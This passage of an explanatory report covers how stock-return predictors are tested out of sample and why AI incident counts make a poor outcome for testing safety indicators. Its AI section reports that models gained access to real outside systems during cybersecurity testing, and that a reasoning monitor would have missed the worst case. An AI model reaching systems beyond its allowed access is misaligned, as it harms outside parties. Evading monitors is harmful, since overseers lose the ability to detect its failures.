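They simulated histories in which the book-to-market ratio had a stable relation to returns, with the slope they had estimated from the full sample. The out-of-sample test was significant in 42% of all the histories, but in 67% of those with a significant in-sample result. The rate among histories with a significant in-sample result was 77% for the investment-capital ratio, 78% for net share issuance and 85% for the equity share of new issues. If all four relations were real and stable, about one should have failed the out-of-sample test,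 but three did. This suggests that not all four were real and stable, but it isn't decisive because the four results aren't independent.

The simulations also treated the estimated slopes as the true ones. If selection had inflated those slopes, the true relations would be weaker and would fail more often than these percentages suggest. Welch and Goyal also report that the book-to-market ratio had positive out-of-sample performance in 78% of the simulations and never did as badly as in the real data. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because in the real data its typical forecast error was only 0.01 percentage points larger than the benchmark's. Nearly all of the other 22% of simulations would therefore have to be close to ties.

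Welch and Goyal's other reply, that the forecasts got worse as data accumulated, is harder to answer. They point out that a test that gave less weight to the early forecasts would have more power and would make all their models look even worse. They also ran a standard test of whether the coefficients were stable. With data starting in 1927, the test rejected stability for every monthly model and all but three of the annual ones.

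A long run of bad forecasts can happen by chance. In the 2005 draft of *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson reported that a real predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to do badly for an extended period.

### Limits on slopes and forecasts

Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would have followed the regressions as literally as in the re-test. An investor who estimated a negative slope on the earnings-price ratio in the early 1930s would have doubted the estimate, because in theory the slope should be positive. Campbell and Thompson set a slope to zero whenever it had the wrong sign. They also set any negative forecast of the premium to zero, because investors who dislike risk should not hold stocks they expect to earn less than government debt.

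The second limit can make a large difference. In the invented five-year series, the regression predicted premiums of −10% and −8%, but the actual premiums were 2% and 3%. Raising both forecasts to zero reduces the regression's total squared error from 265 to 13 and raises the out-of-sample R² from −1.98 to 0.85 (1 − 13/89).

The gains on real data were much smaller but consistent. In monthly forecasts, the limits never made a predictor worse and nearly always improved it. The limit on slopes made the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample R² positive, and the limit on forecasts did the same for the long-term bond yield. In annual forecasts with both limits, all four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2%. The equity share of new issues and the consumption-wealth variables still did worse than the historical average.

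The limit on slopes may involve some hindsight, because Campbell and Thompson checked the expected signs against the full sample. This matters little for valuation ratios, whose expected sign is fairly obvious, but more for variables such as inflation, where an investor in 1930 might not have known which sign to expect.

Campbell and Thompson also tried forecasts with no estimated slope at all. In a company that grows at a steady rate, the return to shareholders is the dividend yield plus the growth rate. Growth comes from the earnings that the company keeps and reinvests:

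expected return = dividends ÷ price + (1 − dividends ÷ earnings) × return on equity

For example, if the dividend yield is 3%, companies pay out half of their earnings and the return on equity is 6%, the expected return is 3% + 0.5 × 6%, or 6%. The version that forecasts the premium also subtracts the historical average interest rate after inflation.

Across the valuation ratios tested this way, the monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% for ordinary regressions and from 0.24% to 0.97% when theory fixed the coefficients. The formula is slightly wrong because real companies don't grow at a steady rate, but it can still forecast better than an estimated slope if the error it introduces is smaller than the noise it removes.

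These R² values look negligible, but Campbell and Thompson showed that an investor should compare them with the square of the stock market's Sharpe ratio. When both numbers are small, the proportional increase in average return from using a predictor is approximately

increase in average return ≈ R² ÷ (Sharpe ratio)²

A predictor based on ten years of earnings had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. The monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 was 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. Together, these figures imply a 36% higher average return (0.43/1.2), or about 1.7 percentage points a year for a moderately risk-averse investor.

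Part of that gain is a reward for taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson also calculated the risk-adjusted gain for an investor who could not bet against stocks and could borrow at most half of their capital. It was commonly about half a percentage point a year before trading costs. They added that investors should distrust any regression with a large R², because the profits it implies would be too large to believe.

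### The cost of estimating a slope

Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, reduced the problem to a simple approximation:

expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t

Here t is the number of past periods used to fit the regression. The true R² is the share of the premium's variance that the predictor would explain if the investor knew the exact coefficients.

The 1/t comes from the regression's one extra estimate. If the premium varies around the true line with variance σ², estimating the historical average adds about σ²/t to its expected squared error. The regression requires two estimates, an intercept and a slope, which add about 2σ²/t. But the regression also accounts for the variation that the predictor explains, which remains in the average's error. The difference between the two expected squared errors, divided by σ², gives the rule.

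With 240 months of data, the usual minimum in these tests, 1/t is about 0.4%. A predictor with a lower true R² than that should be expected to do worse than the average. Guo and Wachter estimated the true R² of the 46 predictors in the 2024 re-test from their in-sample t-statistics:

estimated true R² = (t-statistic² − 1) ÷ number of observations

The formula subtracts 1 from the squared t-statistic because a useless predictor's squared t-statistic averages about 1 by chance. Negative results were set to zero. The resulting R² estimates averaged 0.14%, less than half the average in-sample R² of 0.32%. With an R² of 0.14%, the regression needs about 714 months of data, or 60 years, before its next forecast can be expected to be as accurate as the average past return.

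The table applies the rule to a useless predictor, one of average strength and a much stronger one.

| Months of data | Expected R² if true R² is 0 (%) | If true R² is 0.14% (%) | If true R² is 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | −0.42 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| 500 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| 1,200 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The useless predictor and the average one differ by only 0.14 percentage points in every row, which is very hard to detect in data as noisy as stock returns. For annual forecasts, the penalty is about 5% after twenty years (1/20). Switching to monthly data doesn't remove the problem, because the true R² of a slow-moving predictor is also much smaller over a month than over a year.

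To check the rule under more realistic conditions, Guo and Wachter simulated 46 predictors over the same dates as the real ones. They ran 1,000 simulations in which all the predictors were useless and 1,000 in which all were real, with varying strengths. The average out-of-sample R² was typically −0.22% even when every predictor was real, compared with −0.38% when every predictor was useless. The results varied so much between simulations that the two cases overlapped heavily.

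The average for the real data was −0.62%, worse than the typical result in either case. About two-thirds of that comes from one predictor, the variance premium in option prices, which scored −19.51%. Without it, the average is about −0.20%, close to the typical result for real predictors.

The rule can't explain why some of the forecasts Welch and Goyal tested were good early and bad late. It assumes a stable relation, and its penalty falls from 0.42% after 240 months to 0.10% after 1,000. Possible explanations include an unstable relation or a long run of bad luck.

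The rule helps to explain why Campbell and Thompson's limits worked. Guo and Wachter tried capping forecasts at twice the historical average, a limit with no basis in economic theory. The cap raised the median out-of-sample R² from −0.25% to −0.09%, nearly as much as the ban on negative forecasts, which raised it to −0.06%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from removing extreme forecasts, high or low. They also took coefficients from economic models for eight predictors, and all eight then had a positive out-of-sample R².

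### Portfolios that use only a predictor's direction

If the size of the slope is so hard to estimate, one alternative is to test whether a predictor at least points in the right direction. Guo and Wachter built a portfolio for each predictor and adjusted it every month using only past data:

1. Subtract the predictor's average so far from its current value. Bet on the stock market if the result is positive and against it if negative, with a larger bet when the predictor is further from its average.
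2. Reverse the bets if this strategy has lost money up to that point.
3. Scale the bets so that the portfolio's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 5%, with no bet larger than three times the investor's capital.

A portfolio that usually bets on the market will make money over time even if its predictor is useless, because the equity premium is positive on average. To remove this effect, Guo and Wachter measured each portfolio's alpha, the intercept in the regression

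portfolio return = alpha + beta × equity premium + error

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the average return that remains after subtracting the part due to that movement. A positive alpha means an investor who already holds stocks could benefit from adding some of the portfolio.

The average alpha was 0.161% a month (t-statistic 4.57) over the whole period and 0.112% (t-statistic 4.40) from 1946 onwards. Guo and Wachter concluded that the published predictors had worked overall, although 30 of the 46 had a negative out-of-sample R² with no limits on the forecasts.

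The two measures can disagree because a forecast can get the direction right and still miss by more than the benchmark does. Suppose the benchmark forecasts a premium of 0%, the regression forecasts 3% and the actual premium is 1%. The regression's squared error is 4 and the benchmark's is 1, so the out-of-sample R² falls. The portfolio still makes money, because it held stocks and the premium was positive.

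To get a good out-of-sample R², an investor must therefore know how much betting on a predictor will earn as well as which way to bet. Guo and Wachter argue that markets make this knowledge unlikely. The regression slope equals the average return on a portfolio that bets on stocks when the predictor is high and against them when it is low. An investor could estimate the slope precisely from a short record only if that portfolio earned almost the same return every month. That profit would be nearly riskless, so other investors would soon trade it away.

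They also tested portfolios that used the estimated size of the slope. These tended to have their largest positions early on, when the estimates were least reliable. The direction-only portfolios earned an extra 5 basis points a month after controlling for the market and the size-based portfolios, while the size-based portfolios earned almost nothing extra after controlling for the market and the direction-only ones. In the simulations, using the estimated size began to help only with about twenty times as much data.

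Alpha also separated real from useless predictors better than the out-of-sample R² did. In 90% of the simulations with useless predictors, the average alpha was between −7.3 and 5.6 basis points. With real predictors, the range was 2.6 to 20.7. The comparable average in the actual data, with each predictor weighted equally, was 9.7.

This is evidence about the predictors as a group, and it helps little in choosing among them. Of the 46 alphas, 31 were positive, but only six had a t-statistic above 2. Ranking predictors by alpha can also give very different results from ranking them by other measures. The predictor with the best out-of-sample R², 4.72%, had an alpha of about 1 basis point. The ratio of dividends to earnings had an alpha of 59 basis points, one of the highest, even though its in-sample t-statistic was only 0.08. Guo and Wachter attribute this high alpha to good results in the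 volatile early part of the sample.

Selection can inflate alphas too, because the portfolios' returns cover many of the same years that economists used to choose the predictors. The simulations don't account for this because nobody selects their useless predictors. Years outside the original studies are a better guide, and the average alpha after publication was close to zero.

The 2024 re-test had also included portfolios that didn't depend on the estimated slope, but its results were much less favourable. Its standard was whether they earned more than simply holding stocks. Guo and Wachter consider this too strict, because a portfolio with a lower return can still be worth adding if it earns money at different times from stocks. They calculate that adding an average of all the portfolios, adjusted to remove most of their market exposure, would have raised a moderately risk-averse investor's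 risk-adjusted return from 0.25% to 0.37% a month between 1926 and 2024, before trading costs.

### Stambaugh's bias

Some predictors look better in-sample than they are, even if nobody selected them for their fit. The economist Robert Stambaugh analysed this bias in *Predictive regressions* (1999). It affects slow-moving predictors that contain the share price, such as the dividend-price ratio.

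Suppose the ratio drifts up and down but has no power to predict returns. A researcher with fifty years of data judges whether it is high or low by comparing it with its average over the whole period. If it starts well above that average, it must spend later years below it. The ratio usually falls because share prices rise, so returns tend to be good while it falls. High ratios therefore seem to precede high returns. But an investor at the start could not have known that the ratio was high, because the average depends on what happened later.

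Lewellen (2004), in *Predicting returns with financial ratios*, gives the approximation behind the usual correction. Estimates of the ratio's autocorrelation φ are too low by about (1 + 3φ)/T on average, where T is the number of periods. This carries over to the slope:

bias in slope ≈ −γ × (1 + 3φ) ÷ T

Here γ is the change in the return that accompanies a one-unit surprise in the ratio. It is negative for valuation ratios, so the slope estimate is biased upward.

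Lewellen simulated 300 months of data with a true slope of zero, φ of 0.99 and values that imply a γ of about −18.4. The formula gives a bias of 18.4 × 3.97 ÷ 300, or about 0.24. More than 85% of the estimated slopes in his simulation were positive, compared with about half for an unbiased method.

The correction can remove most of an apparent relation. For US stock returns from 1946 to 2000, Lewellen estimated a slope of 0.92 on the logarithm of the dividend yield. Stambaugh's correction reduced the slope to 0.20, and one that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Cochrane reports a similar change in Stambaugh's results for 1952–1996, where the probability of a chance result rose from 2% to 15%.

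Lewellen argued that the usual correction can be too large because it subtracts the average bias over all possible samples and ignores what the actual sample reveals about its own bias. He estimated the ratio's autocorrelation at 0.997. A true value above 1 would mean that the ratio tends to explode, which makes little economic sense, so the estimate could be too low by at most 0.003. This limits the bias in the slope to about 0.25 and leaves a corrected slope of 0.66, with a t-statistic of 4.67. The same data can give weak or strong evidence of predictability, depending on whether the researcher assumes that the autocorrelation can't exceed 1.

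The bias also affects forecasts on new data. It is inversely proportional to the sample length T, so a slope estimated from twenty years of data has two and a half times the bias of one estimated from fifty. Early forecasts therefore tend to react too strongly to the ratio. The 1/t rule omits this bias because it assumes that surprises in the predictor are unrelated to surprises in returns, so it probably understates the penalty for valuation ratios. Welch and Goyal's bootstrap preserved the relationship between these surprises, so their significance levels allow for the bias, but their in-sample R² values don't.

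Forecasts over several years have a similar bias. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) found that it grows as the forecast period gets longer relative to the sample. The bias is larger when the periods overlap, even though overlapping periods provide more observations. Correcting for the bias substantially reduced earlier estimates of long-run predictability.

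## Returns before discovery and after publication

Simulations can show that a cause could have produced the failures in the re-tests, but not that it did. The timing of a predictor's failure gives more direct evidence, because selection, instability and reaction should take effect at different times. A predictor's history can be divided into four periods around the study that introduced it. The table shows how strong the predictor should be in each period if only one of these causes affected it.

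| Period | Selection | Instability | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the original sample | Weak | Strong or weak | Strong |
| Within the original sample | Strong, partly through luck | Strong | Strong |
| After the sample, before publication | Weak | Strong or weak | Strong, or slightly weaker if investors read drafts |
| After publication | Equally weak | Strong or weak, with no particular change at publication | Weaker |

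The years before the original sample are especially useful. If economists picked a predictor because it fitted the data from 1950 to 1990, their choice can't have affected how well it worked in the 1930s, and investors then couldn't have read the article. A predictor that also did well in the 1930s is probably more than a lucky find, unless the economists already knew the earlier data. The period between the end of the sample and publication helps separate luck from investors' reactions. Any luck in the sample should be gone by then, but most investors haven't yet heard of the predictor, so a further fall in returns after publication suggests that investors are trading on it.

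Instability is harder to identify because a relation can change at any time, for reasons unrelated to research. It can also look like selection, because economists are more likely to notice a relation during decades when it is strong. A real but temporary relation will therefore tend to be weaker before and after the sample in which they found it.

Estimation error is unlikely to explain a fall in returns that begins when a sample ends. Its effect shrinks as data accumulate, regardless of the publication date, and the two main studies that compare periods use portfolios that ignore the size of the estimated slope.

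### Predictors of differences between stocks

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied predictors of which stocks will do better than others, not predictors of the equity premium. They collected 97 company characteristics from 80 published studies. For most of these characteristics, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. On average, the original samples covered 27 years, publication came nearly five years after the samples ended, and another 13 years of data followed publication, up to 2013.

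The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month within the original sample. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's later returns with its own in-sample returns. They estimated that monthly returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

They attribute at most 26 percentage points to statistical bias, which includes selection. This is a maximum because some investors may have read drafts and started trading before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 points (58 minus 26) to trading by investors who learned from the published article.

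The sizes of the two falls are uncertain. The first has a standard error of 0.077 points, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 52% of the in-sample return. The interval for the fall after publication runs from 28% to 88%. The difference between the two falls is statistically significant (p = 0.024), but its size depends on which predictors the study includes. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff estimated falls of about 10% and 35%, the first not significantly different from zero.

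Trading costs also fell and hedge funds grew during these decades, which could have weakened every predictor, published or not. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each predictor with the average of all the predictors in the same month. Returns after publication were still 0.310 points lower, a fall of 53%, so a general decline in predictability can't explain most of the result.

Returns in the first year after the sample ended were about as high as before, although the effect of luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends. They were then more than 0.2 points lower until two years after publication, and about 0.4 points lower in the third and fourth years. This slow fall looks more like investors gradually learning about a predictor than like selection. But each estimate uses only a few months of data per predictor, and McLean and Pontiff warn against reading too much into them.

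Their data on trading are more helpful, because selection alone gives no reason to expect trading to change. After publication, trading volume in the stocks concerned was about 19% higher than in the original samples, after allowing for the general growth in trading. Investors also bet more heavily against the stocks that the predictor marked as overpriced. In the original samples, the share of a company's stock that investors had borrowed and sold was 0.14 percentage points higher for those stocks than for the ones marked as underpriced. The difference grew by 0.17 points after the sample ended and by 0.32 points after publication. The increase in these bets is weaker evidence than the increase in trading volume, because the test did not control for the general growth in such bets.

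Before publication, a predictor's returns also rose and fell with those of other unpublished predictors but had no relation to those of published ones. After publication, the pattern reversed. We would expect this if the same investors were trading on many published predictors, since they would tend to trade on them all at the same time.

These percentages don't apply directly to predictors of the equity premium. An investor who buys some stocks and bets against others can cancel out most of the market's movement. Someone who times the whole market is exposed to that movement, so investors may be slower to trade away profits from market timing.

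### Predictors of the whole market

Guo and Wachter made a similar comparison for the 46 market predictors in the 2024 re-test, using the alpha of their direction-only portfolios. Alpha is the average return that the market's own movement doesn't account for. Later researchers had extended many of the data series backwards, so some portfolios had returns from before the original study's sample. The second pair of columns covers only predictors whose authors had explained them as a reward for risk or in another way consistent with rational investors.

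| Period | Alpha, all predictors (% a month) | t-statistic | Alpha, rational explanation (% a month) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the original sample | 0.315 | 2.97 | 0.421 | 3.05 |
| Within it | 0.201 | 4.86 | 0.191 | 4.19 |
| After it | 0.007 | 0.16 | 0.041 | 0.92 |

Guo and Wachter describe the last period as post-publication, but it starts at the end of the original sample and so includes the years before the article was published. The table therefore can't show whether alphas fell before or after investors could read the article.

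The pre-sample alpha is good evidence that economists had found more than lucky patterns. Across all predictors, it was somewhat higher than the in-sample alpha, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Those early years also had the least data for determining a predictor's direction, which would have tended to lower the alpha. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.11% to 0.52%, and the lower end is about half the in-sample alpha, so selection could still have inflated the published results considerably.

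The fall after the sample is clearer. The 95% interval for the final alpha runs from about −0.08% to 0.09%, so even its upper end is less than half the in-sample alpha, and the difference between the two alphas is significant (p = 0.002). However, the mix of predictors differs between periods. Each portfolio starts only after 20 years of data, so predictors based on option prices, whose records begin in the 1990s, are not in the pre-sample average.

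Guo and Wachter infer that trading after publication removed the profits. If they are right, an investor should ignore published market predictors but might reasonably trade on a private discovery backed by equally strong evidence. The 2024 re-test had given investors little reason to trust either published predictors or private discoveries.

Their inference is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the relation had weakened for other reasons. Each predictor's post-sample months are its most recent, so anything that made markets harder to predict in recent decades would lower the final alpha. McLean and Pontiff could compare published and unpublished predictors in the same month and look for changes in trading. Guo and Wachter report neither test for the market predictors.

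The predictors with rational explanations also complicate the inference. If a high return compensates investors for risk, publicity should not remove it, because investors who dislike the risk will still demand compensation. Yet the alpha for this group fell to 0.041%, significantly below its pre-sample level (p = 0.009). Guo and Wachter suggest that the risk explanations were wrong, or that investors who don't mind these risks entered the market after publication. But the predictors may have been weakening before anyone could have reacted to the articles, since the group's alpha had already dropped from 0.421% to 0.191% between the pre-sample and in-sample periods (p = 0.07).

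### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in a quantity that a forecast depends on. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008), in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, argued that the normal level of valuation ratios had shifted. After they adjusted for these shifts, the relation between the adjusted ratios and later returns was significant and stable in-sample.

Such a shift can cause a large forecast error, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average premium is 6%, and the forecast rises 4 points for each point the dividend-price ratio is above its normal level. The normal level used to be 4% but has dropped to 2%, and the ratio is now 2.5%. An investor who still uses the old level forecasts 6 + 4 × (2.5 − 4), or 0%. The correct forecast is 6 + 4 × (2.5 − 2), or 8%. The investor has the right slope but thinks stocks are expensive, when they are slightly cheap,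 because the normal level is out of date.

An investor who knows that a break has happened still has to estimate the ratio's new level. If the investor puts it somewhere between 1.5% and 3%, the forecast could be anything from 4% to 10%. The ratio moves so slowly that even ten years of new data give only a rough idea of where it will settle. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found that uncertainty about the size of the shifts, more than about their dates, made returns hard to forecast in real time. Adjusting the ratio using the full sample relies on the same kind of hindsight that made the consumption-wealth ratio look like a better predictor than it was.

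Such breaks could explain some of the post-sample fall in Guo and Wachter's alphas even if investors did not react. An outdated average can put their portfolios on the wrong side of the market for years. Guo and Wachter acknowledge that the portfolios need a reasonably stable average, but they consider the predictors stable enough as a group.

Breaks also affect forecasts of when stock-level strategies will do well. Nguyen (2023), in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Factor Return Predictors*, tested nine predictors on 92 such strategies, and the median out-of-sample R² was negative for eight of the nine. He then tested a method that forecasts a few common components of the strategies' returns, and found breaks in the predictive relations for three of the five largest components.

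The results of that method depended heavily on which data he used to fit it. With book-to-market ratios as the predictor, the average out-of-sample R² was 0.64% when he fitted the model on one part of the sample and tested it on the other. It was −0.11% when he refitted the model each period on all past data, and −0.31% when he used only a moving window of recent data. A moving window discards outdated relations but leaves less data for estimating the current one. Combining several predictors worked better, with an average R² between 0.52% and 1.08%, perhaps because they don't all stop working at the same time.

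### Short periods of predictability

Investors' reaction to predictors can also cause instability. Timmermann (2008, *Elusive return predictability*) argued that investors' search for forecasting models changes how returns behave, so a model can work only for a while. The models he tested did poorly most of the time, with occasional short periods of modest success. If he is right, a predictor may fade before any economist publishes it, because investors can find it on their own. McLean and Pontiff's method would then count some of the investors' reaction as statistical bias.

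Predictability might also depend on the business cycle. Henkel, Martin and Nardari (2008), in *Time-Varying Short-Horizon Predictability*, found that in seven developed countries, predictors such as dividends and short-term interest rates worked much less well during expansions than during recessions. This fits Welch and Goyal's observation that many predictors owed much of their success to the 1973–75 recession. The predictors are still hard to use, because economists usually identify a recession months after it has begun.

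The best-known attempt to find such periods in real time had problems. In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2018) reported that US stock returns were predictable in short "pockets" separated by long stretches with little or no predictability. In the version published in 2023, they first forecast returns from past data. They then counted the market as being in a pocket when they estimated that those forecasts were likely to be more accurate than the historical average.

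Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the original code used future data and concluded that correcting this invalidated most of the original findings. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann acknowledged the error in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* (2024). They had accidentally used an old function that used data from before and after each date, so an investor could not have identified the pockets at the time. The return forecasts had used only past data. With the corrected code, many more pockets appeared, some lasting a single day, and the evidence that returns were predictable inside them became much weaker or disappeared.

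Farmer and colleagues then pulled the return forecasts strongly towards zero to reduce noise and ignored pockets shorter than 21 trading days. They report that this restored all their main conclusions, and that pulling the forecasts towards zero by other amounts gave similar results. However, only 11 of the 54 pockets they found for the dividend-price ratio passed a test designed to exclude chance findings. They also chose this method after the original one had failed on the same data, which increases the risk that the new results are due to chance. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) later found that predictability had declined significantly in recent decades and that any profits from pockets were highly sensitive to trading costs.

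### How many stock-level predictors replicate

Economists also disagree about how many stock-level predictors were ever real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu wrote in 2016 that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false", because researchers had tested so many candidates without raising the threshold for significance. In 2020, Hou, Xue and Zhang re-tested a large set of predictors and found that only 35% had significant returns, or 18% after correcting for the number of tests.

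In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reached the opposite conclusion using 153 predictors. To explain the difference, they started from the 35% figure and changed the method one step at a time.

| Step | Share that replicate (%) |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35.0 |
| Use longer data, more predictors and different portfolio rules | 55.6 |
| Drop predictors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3 |
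| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4 |
| Add a standard correction for the number of tests | 75.6 |
| Replace it with a Bayesian correction | 82.4 |

Most of the gap is unrelated to the number of tests. Switching from raw returns to alpha adds 21 percentage points, while the standard correction for multiple tests subtracts seven. Jensen and colleagues justify the switch with a strategy that buys low-risk stocks and bets against high-risk ones. The theory behind it predicts a positive alpha but a raw return near zero or below, so a test of raw returns would count a correct prediction as a failure. Their argument is sound for that strategy, but the switch means that the 35% and 82.4% figures partly measure different things.

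The Bayesian correction starts by assuming that every alpha is zero and moves away from that assumption as evidence accumulates. Evidence for one predictor also counts partly for similar ones, so many related predictors can strengthen the case for each. Selection could distort the starting assumptions, because economists rarely see the predictors that failed. When Jensen and colleagues set these assumptions in ways that publication could not bias, the share fell only to 81.5%, or 79.8% with extra caution. The share was also 82.4% in data from 93 countries, which is reassuring because most of the original researchers had searched only US data. According to the article's disclosure, two of the three authors work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

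Jensen and colleagues expect even a real predictor's returns to fall somewhat on new data, so they don't take McLean and Pontiff's 58% fall after publication as proof that the original findings were false. But the fall in their own data was somewhat larger than their model predicted, which they attribute to trading, data mining or both.

Researchers disagree even about the size of the fall. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and Zimmermann that, after correcting for bias, US returns dropped by only 12% following publication. They also cite Jacobs and Müller, who found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Since anyone in the world could read the articles, this could mean investors traded mainly on the US versions of these predictors. It would also fit selection, because choosing predictors that did well by luck in US data inflates their pre-publication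 returns there but not elsewhere.

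## AI incident records and investigations as the outcome to predict

Economists testing a stock-return predictor agree on what the market returned in a given year, but people testing an AI safety indicator have no outcome that well established. The number of recorded incidents is the obvious candidate, but it can rise because people use AI more or because someone started looking for incidents, even if the systems behave no worse.

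### What the databases count

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that a non-profit group maintains. Its editors filter the submissions and combine all reports of one event into a single incident. A related project at MIT sorts the incidents into seven risk areas, such as misinformation and malicious use. Stanford University's AI Index uses the database for its annual incident count, which was 233 for 2024.

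The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about AI and harm, group those that describe the same event, and classify each event. The OECD calls an event that led to harm an "incident" and one that could have led to harm a "hazard". If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, the AI Incident Database could accept this as an incident, because it includes near misses. The OECD would class it as a hazard, and its monitor would include it only if a news article reported it.

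An incident database can be much larger if it includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a review of how nine US industries report accidents, cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a database that accepts near misses would hold about five times as many events as one that doesn't. Near misses are also the events people are most likely to overlook or not bother to report.

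### Why a count can rise without worse behaviour

If AI use doubles and the share of incidents recorded rises from 10% to 15%, the number of recorded incidents triples with no change in the misbehaviour rate. A tester could correct for the growth in use by dividing the count by the amount of use, but developers seldom publish how many conversations or agent hours each model handles.

Detection of incidents can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had also gained access to real outside systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. In August, Anthropic found a batch of runs that this review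 had missed, which included an incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The public record for January 2026 therefore changed in September, and it might never have changed if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

Some models' failures are also harder to detect than others'. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring software, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught these incidents. It would have missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning made it look as if nothing real was at stake. A model whose reasoning makes its failures look harmless will therefore have fewer recorded failures than one whose failures are obvious.

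A monitor built on news articles partly measures editors' interest. Chatbot errors that made headlines a few years ago may no longer be reported, and a dramatic hacking story can lead reporters to look for similar ones.

New laws will also raise incident counts. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. Mandatory reporting can produce far more reports than voluntary reporting. By one estimate they cite, 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. If more AI developers are required to report, recorded incidents could jump from one year to the next even if the systems behave no differently.

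The wording of a reporting rule also affects what gets reported. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, so companies didn't report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The tighter rule probably led to more official reports but less actual harm.

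Voluntary reporting systems depend on trust. US aviation workers have sent over two million reports since 1975 to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. A railway version attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be just as reluctant to join, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models. Even the aviation scheme would be a poor source of outcomes for testing an indicator. Its purpose is to find out what goes wrong, and reports could rise because flying has become more dangerous or just because workers trust NASA more.

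### A forecast of recorded incidents

In January 2026, a team at a forecasting hackathon predicted that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. That means growth of 43% to 62% every year for five years. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to annual totals going back to the 1990s. In outline:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × years since 2021

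The last term is zero before 2021, so growth can speed up from that point. The team gave recent years extra weight and scaled up the latest year's incomplete count using the usual monthly pattern of reports. It then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range that should contain the true count nine times out of ten.

The team tested the method by forecasting 2022–2024 from earlier data. Its forecasts did not beat the benchmark every year, but they did much better than it in 2024, when incidents surged. The benchmark extended the recent average, which is a sensible way to forecast stock returns. An average lags behind a series that keeps rising, however, so almost any model that includes growth will beat it in a year of fast growth.

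The bend in 2021 probably also introduced look-ahead bias, since a forecaster at the end of that year would hardly have known that growth had just changed. The team set the width of its ranges from the errors in this test, so those three years can't be used to check whether the ranges are right.

Later years can provide a fairer test. Someone should save the forecast and a copy of the database now, then count each year's incidents after the same delay, perhaps twelve months, because editors add many of them late. The forecast should be more accurate than either repeating the previous year's count or increasing that count by the recent growth rate. Measuring the errors in logarithms makes sense because it treats forecasts of double and half the true number as equally bad. The test doesn't have to wait until 2030, because at the predicted growth rates the count should at least double within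 two years.

Even a good score would show only that the team can forecast what ends up in the database. The team acknowledged this and noted that a single person had compiled half of the reports. If that person stopped, the forecast could fail in a year when AI did more damage than ever. Chance matters much less at this scale, because a Poisson count typically varies by about its square root, which is about 15, or 7%, for a count of 233.

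### Correlation between two rising series

When a safety indicator rises along with the incident count, that is very weak evidence that the indicator works, as these invented figures show.

| Year | Test prompts failed (%) | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 | 120 |
| 3 | 15 | 180 |
| 4 | 19 | 200 |
| 5 | 20 | 260 |

The correlation is 0.93, which is significant by an ordinary test (p ≈ 0.02). But incidents correlate even more strongly with the year number (0.99). Anything else that rose steadily over those five years, such as the number of AI conferences, would correlate about as well.

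The correlation between the yearly changes, however, is −1. The failure rate rose by 4, 1, 4 and 1 points, while incidents rose by 20, 60, 20 and 60, so incidents rose least in the years when the failure rate rose most. Four changes are too few to prove anything, but they show that the 0.93 came entirely from the shared trend.

The ordinary test goes wrong because it treats the five yearly totals as independent observations, when each is mostly a continuation of the last. The equity premium rarely causes this problem because it varies from year to year with little trend. For incident counts, a tester should at least check whether the indicator improves on a forecast that already includes the trend. Comparing models in use at the same time would be better, but developers would have to publish their exposure.

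### The July 2026 test incident

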